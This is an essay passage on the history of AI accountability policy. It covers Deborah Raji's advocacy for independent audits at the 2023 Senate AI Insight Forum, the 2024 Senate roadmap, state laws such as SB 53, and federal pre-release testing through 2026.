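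Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that outside testing of these models lagged well behind its equivalent in software security. They asked developers to accept flaw reports in a standard form and to promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports on, since a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's. These measures closely resemble Raji's 2021 proposals for incident reporting and protection from lawsuits, but a developer could adopt much of the 2025 proposals voluntarily and withdraw them later.

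Outside evaluators now accept limits on what they can publish in exchange for access to AI models, as in the evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, examined the model before OpenAI released it. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which gave METR information no ordinary customer could get. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, a condition METR itself disclosed. The arrangement is hard to classify because METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for such work, which removes one conflict of interest, but a contract still governed what it could publish.

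This trade is probably worthwhile for some questions, since an auditor who insisted on complete independence would have seen much less. But it also gives the company a choice that a restaurant facing a health inspection doesn't have, because OpenAI could have refused METR's conditions, picked another evaluator or invited nobody. In 2025 Raji co-wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. The report recommended legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents. She had asked for both in 2021, when the products she worried about were mostly much simpler.

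## How the statement was received and what Congress did next

The news reports that mentioned Raji's remarks gave them very little space. In their evening report for the Associated Press, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) wrote that she had tried to emphasise real harms already occurring. Kang reported in the New York Times that Raji had asked Musk about Autopilot and that, according to someone in the room, he did not respond. Neither story connected Raji with independent audits or included what she wanted Congress to do. Her proposals appeared in her later interview with MIT Technology Review and in her essay in The Atlantic.

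The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* introduced Raji as an expert on algorithmic auditing and noted that early coverage had concentrated on the famous guests. The format didn't help her get coverage either. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that each guest got three minutes on a topic of their choosing before a group discussion. Most of Raji's comments corrected other guests, so she probably made them during the discussion, and reporters heard only fragments of it.

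### Whether the senators took it in

In the MIT Technology Review interview, Raji doubted that the senators had absorbed her corrections and said she would have liked "more backup". According to Best of AI's summary of the interview, she thought the day was more a rallying effort than a real discussion of policy.

Schumer's remarks to reporters give Raji's doubt some support. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, he lists curing cancer among the good things AI could bring and doesn't suggest that anyone had challenged the claim. He did name bias as a danger, alongside job losses and doomsday scenarios. Other senators said they had learned something. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, had expected a "nothingburger" but told reporters afterwards that the session was extremely helpful, according to Miller. What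 she learned may well have come from speakers other than Raji.

Raji also said that auditing and outside evaluation had caused the most tension. But *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours behind closed doors* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cited another, unnamed attendee who saw broad support for "some kind of independent assessments". The story appeared at about 1 p.m., so the attendee may not have been describing the whole session.

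Both accounts could be accurate. Companies often call an audit independent even when they hired the auditor. Kang reported that companies had already promised the White House third-party security testing, so an executive could endorse independent assessment without agreeing to anything new. Participants would be more likely to disagree about who picks the auditor, how much the auditor can see and whether the public gets the results.

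### The quarrel over the forum

Schumer left the forum "exhilarated" and called it historic. He said the show of hands for a government role was a message that Congress had to try to act. His critics objected to the closed-door format and the guest list.

Elizabeth Warren said technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". The Daily Beast noted that senators could submit questions only in writing. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Schumer answered that he had closed the meeting so that nobody would "play to the press". He told Kang that future forums would probably be public, but none of them was.

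Hawley's absence mattered for Raji's case. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a government body with the power to audit certain AI systems for harms before licensing them. Although the government would do the auditing, this was much closer to her position than Schumer's framework. Licensing divided the guests too. Microsoft favoured it, while IBM wanted rules for particular risky uses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, doubted that licensing would work. He told The Daily Beast that regulators can license a drug because it has a clearly specified purpose, whereas people can use a general AI model in ways its maker never intended.

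Complaints about the guest list began before the forum. Raji predicted in her post of 31 August that many of the chief executives would act as "talking heads" for their policy and communications teams. Venkatasubramanian thought the first forum would set the tone for the rest and show whose voices Congress took more seriously. Myers West put the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and found it hard to see how they could represent the public.

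Raji was less critical after attending. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be". In the MIT Technology Review interview, she also partly defended inviting celebrities, saying that they drew senators.

Attendance at the later forums suggests that Raji was right about the celebrities' draw. More than 65 senators came to hear Musk and Zuckerberg at the first forum. One guest at the fourth, on 1 November, estimated in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* that about ten senators attended besides the hosts. The Senate was voting on spending amendments that day, which explains part of the drop, and the novelty had worn off. But Miller lists only five besides the hosts at the national security forum in December. Raji would probably have had a much smaller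 audience without the celebrities, though the senators who came to see Musk may have mostly remembered him.

### The autumn of 2023

On 17 October more than 80 civil rights, consumer and labour groups wrote to congressional leaders and committee chairs. They welcomed the inclusion of some civil society representatives at the first forum and urged Congress to focus on harm AI was already doing. Their examples included hiring software that shut out people with disabilities, faulty tools for deciding public benefits, and wrongful arrests, mostly of Black Americans, after false facial recognition matches. The groups asked for accountability but not specifically for audits. The Algorithmic Justice League, where Raji had been a fellow, signed. The letter does not mention her, and many of the signatories had worked on these problems for years, so it is better evidence that her priorities were widely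 shared than that her remarks prompted anyone to act.

The fourth forum covered uses of AI in areas such as health care, lending, hiring and criminal justice, and the agenda included auditing. Seven of its 16 guests came from industry. The others included Arvind Narayanan and Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing firm. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told Miller she was glad the later forums were more diverse but regretted that the unbalanced first one was perhaps the most visible.

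Sixteen people shared only two hours, and several of them told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about bias in banking software but never got another turn. Still, the senators heard directly that the damage was real. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told the guests that unchecked bias could cause "very real harms", especially in marginalised communities, and that the federal government had to help create guardrails.

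Schumer had put "use cases and risk management" on his list of topics in June, before he invited Raji, so she should not be credited with this session. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, was also sceptical of voluntary promises. After the forum on elections a week later, she said that "we can't just rely on voluntary steps".

The four hosts had introduced a bill of their own in October, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would have ordered several studies and set up a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. At the end of November Schumer was still promising broader legislation within "months, not days, not years". On 6 December he closed the last forum by saying work continued on a bipartisan, comprehensive bill, as Fortune (2023) reported.

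### The roadmap against Raji's three demands

The four senators published a 31-page policy roadmap on 15 May 2024 instead of a comprehensive bill. Its recommendations, mostly to Senate committees, were not binding.

On present-day harm, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI "consistently and effectively". It wanted committees to look for gaps in those laws and make sure regulators could get the information needed to enforce them. This fits Raji's argument that existing agencies could already act against products that don't work. On bias, the senators only acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning unequal effects on different groups. But according to their own summary of the fourth forum, participants said AI was already having effects in these areas.

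The senators listed "commercial AI auditing standards", alongside test facilities and bug bounties, among the methods that committees should help to develop and standardise. Shared standards would have met a need, since Raji and her colleagues had complained that AI auditors had none. But the senators did not recommend requiring audits, and they said nothing about giving outside auditors access or protecting them from lawsuits. The word "commercial" suggests audits that companies buy. The senators also wanted any system for managing AI risk to protect proprietary information, and companies could cite that protection as a reason to keep auditors out.

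The roadmap differs most from Raji's position on voluntary promises. The senators encouraged companies to "perform detailed testing and evaluation" and not to release systems that fell short of industry standards, but a company that declined would face no penalty. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, and to consider whether developers and users of AI needed clearer liability for harm. Either step could have led to binding rules, but the senators left open whether such rules were needed.

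The four senators were much more definite about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible". Someone had asked for $32 billion at the first forum, according to Schumer's remarks that day. The contrast is partly political, because two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every line, and legislators find it easier to agree on research funding than on new duties for companies. The document was predictably cautious, and it left Raji's main requests little further forward than they had been in September.

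### The response to the roadmap

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap from the first days. Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had attended the first forum with Raji, praised the roadmap. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups and had also attended, called it a "first small step" but said its focus on innovation overshadowed real-world harms. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix.

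The American Civil Liberties Union came closest to Raji's position on audits. Its lawyer Cody Venzke said the law should require audits of algorithmic decisions and make organisations stop using systems whose harms they could not fix.

Thirteen organisations, including AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, later published a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It groups 206 sources under 11 headings, from racial justice to climate, to argue that Congress had enough evidence to legislate before the forums began. Under one heading, the contributors call for adequate validation and testing of AI systems. They also quote Raji on American legislation: "There's nothing that's been passed". She is not among its contributors or signatories.

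Amba Kak and Myers West of AI Now called the forums a "stalling tactic". According to the shadow report's timeline, Schumer called for speed in May 2023 but brought no AI bill to the floor in the following year. That is a fair criticism of his results, but it is harder to establish that the forums caused the delay. Committees could hold hearings and draft bills throughout, and Congress had failed for years before the forums to pass stricter privacy rules for social media. It may have done little on AI in that time even without them.

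### Laws and testing since 2024

Schumer lost control of the Senate floor when Republicans took the majority in January 2025. Congress has since acted on one present-day harm through the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. In their roadmap, the senators had supported considering such a law. The act relies on prosecution and removal rather than audits, and there is no sign that Congress had passed a general requirement for independent audits of AI systems by early December 2026.

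States went further, though mostly without requiring independent audits. Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed two days after the roadmap appeared, required companies using AI for important decisions such as hiring to assess its impact. As passed, it let companies do these assessments themselves, and lawmakers later postponed its start. In California, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then commissioned the report on frontier AI that Raji co-wrote in 2025.

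California passed a narrower law, SB 53, that September. Developers of the most powerful models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess the most severe risks, but they don't have to use any. The law covers only models trained with enormous computing power, not the hospital software or hiring tools that Raji usually gave as examples. The report she co-wrote had recommended incident reporting, but SB 1047 had already proposed it. She was also one of many contributors, so her part in the report is weak evidence that she influenced the law.

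The federal government took up pre-release testing in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give it access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

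The argument for that description is that a company will hardly feel free to refuse a request after watching the government force a rival to withdraw its product. The argument against it is that the Commerce Department used a separate legal power against Anthropic, and that one forced withdrawal and one request do not make a settled system. A normal licensing scheme would also tell companies what they had to do to get a licence.

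Government testers are at least independent of the companies whose models they examine, and the Anthropic case gave companies a reason to cooperate that the White House promises of 2023 did not. But Raji and her colleagues had also asked for clear standards and published results. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose information about the framework, so outside researchers have little way to judge how good the tests are.
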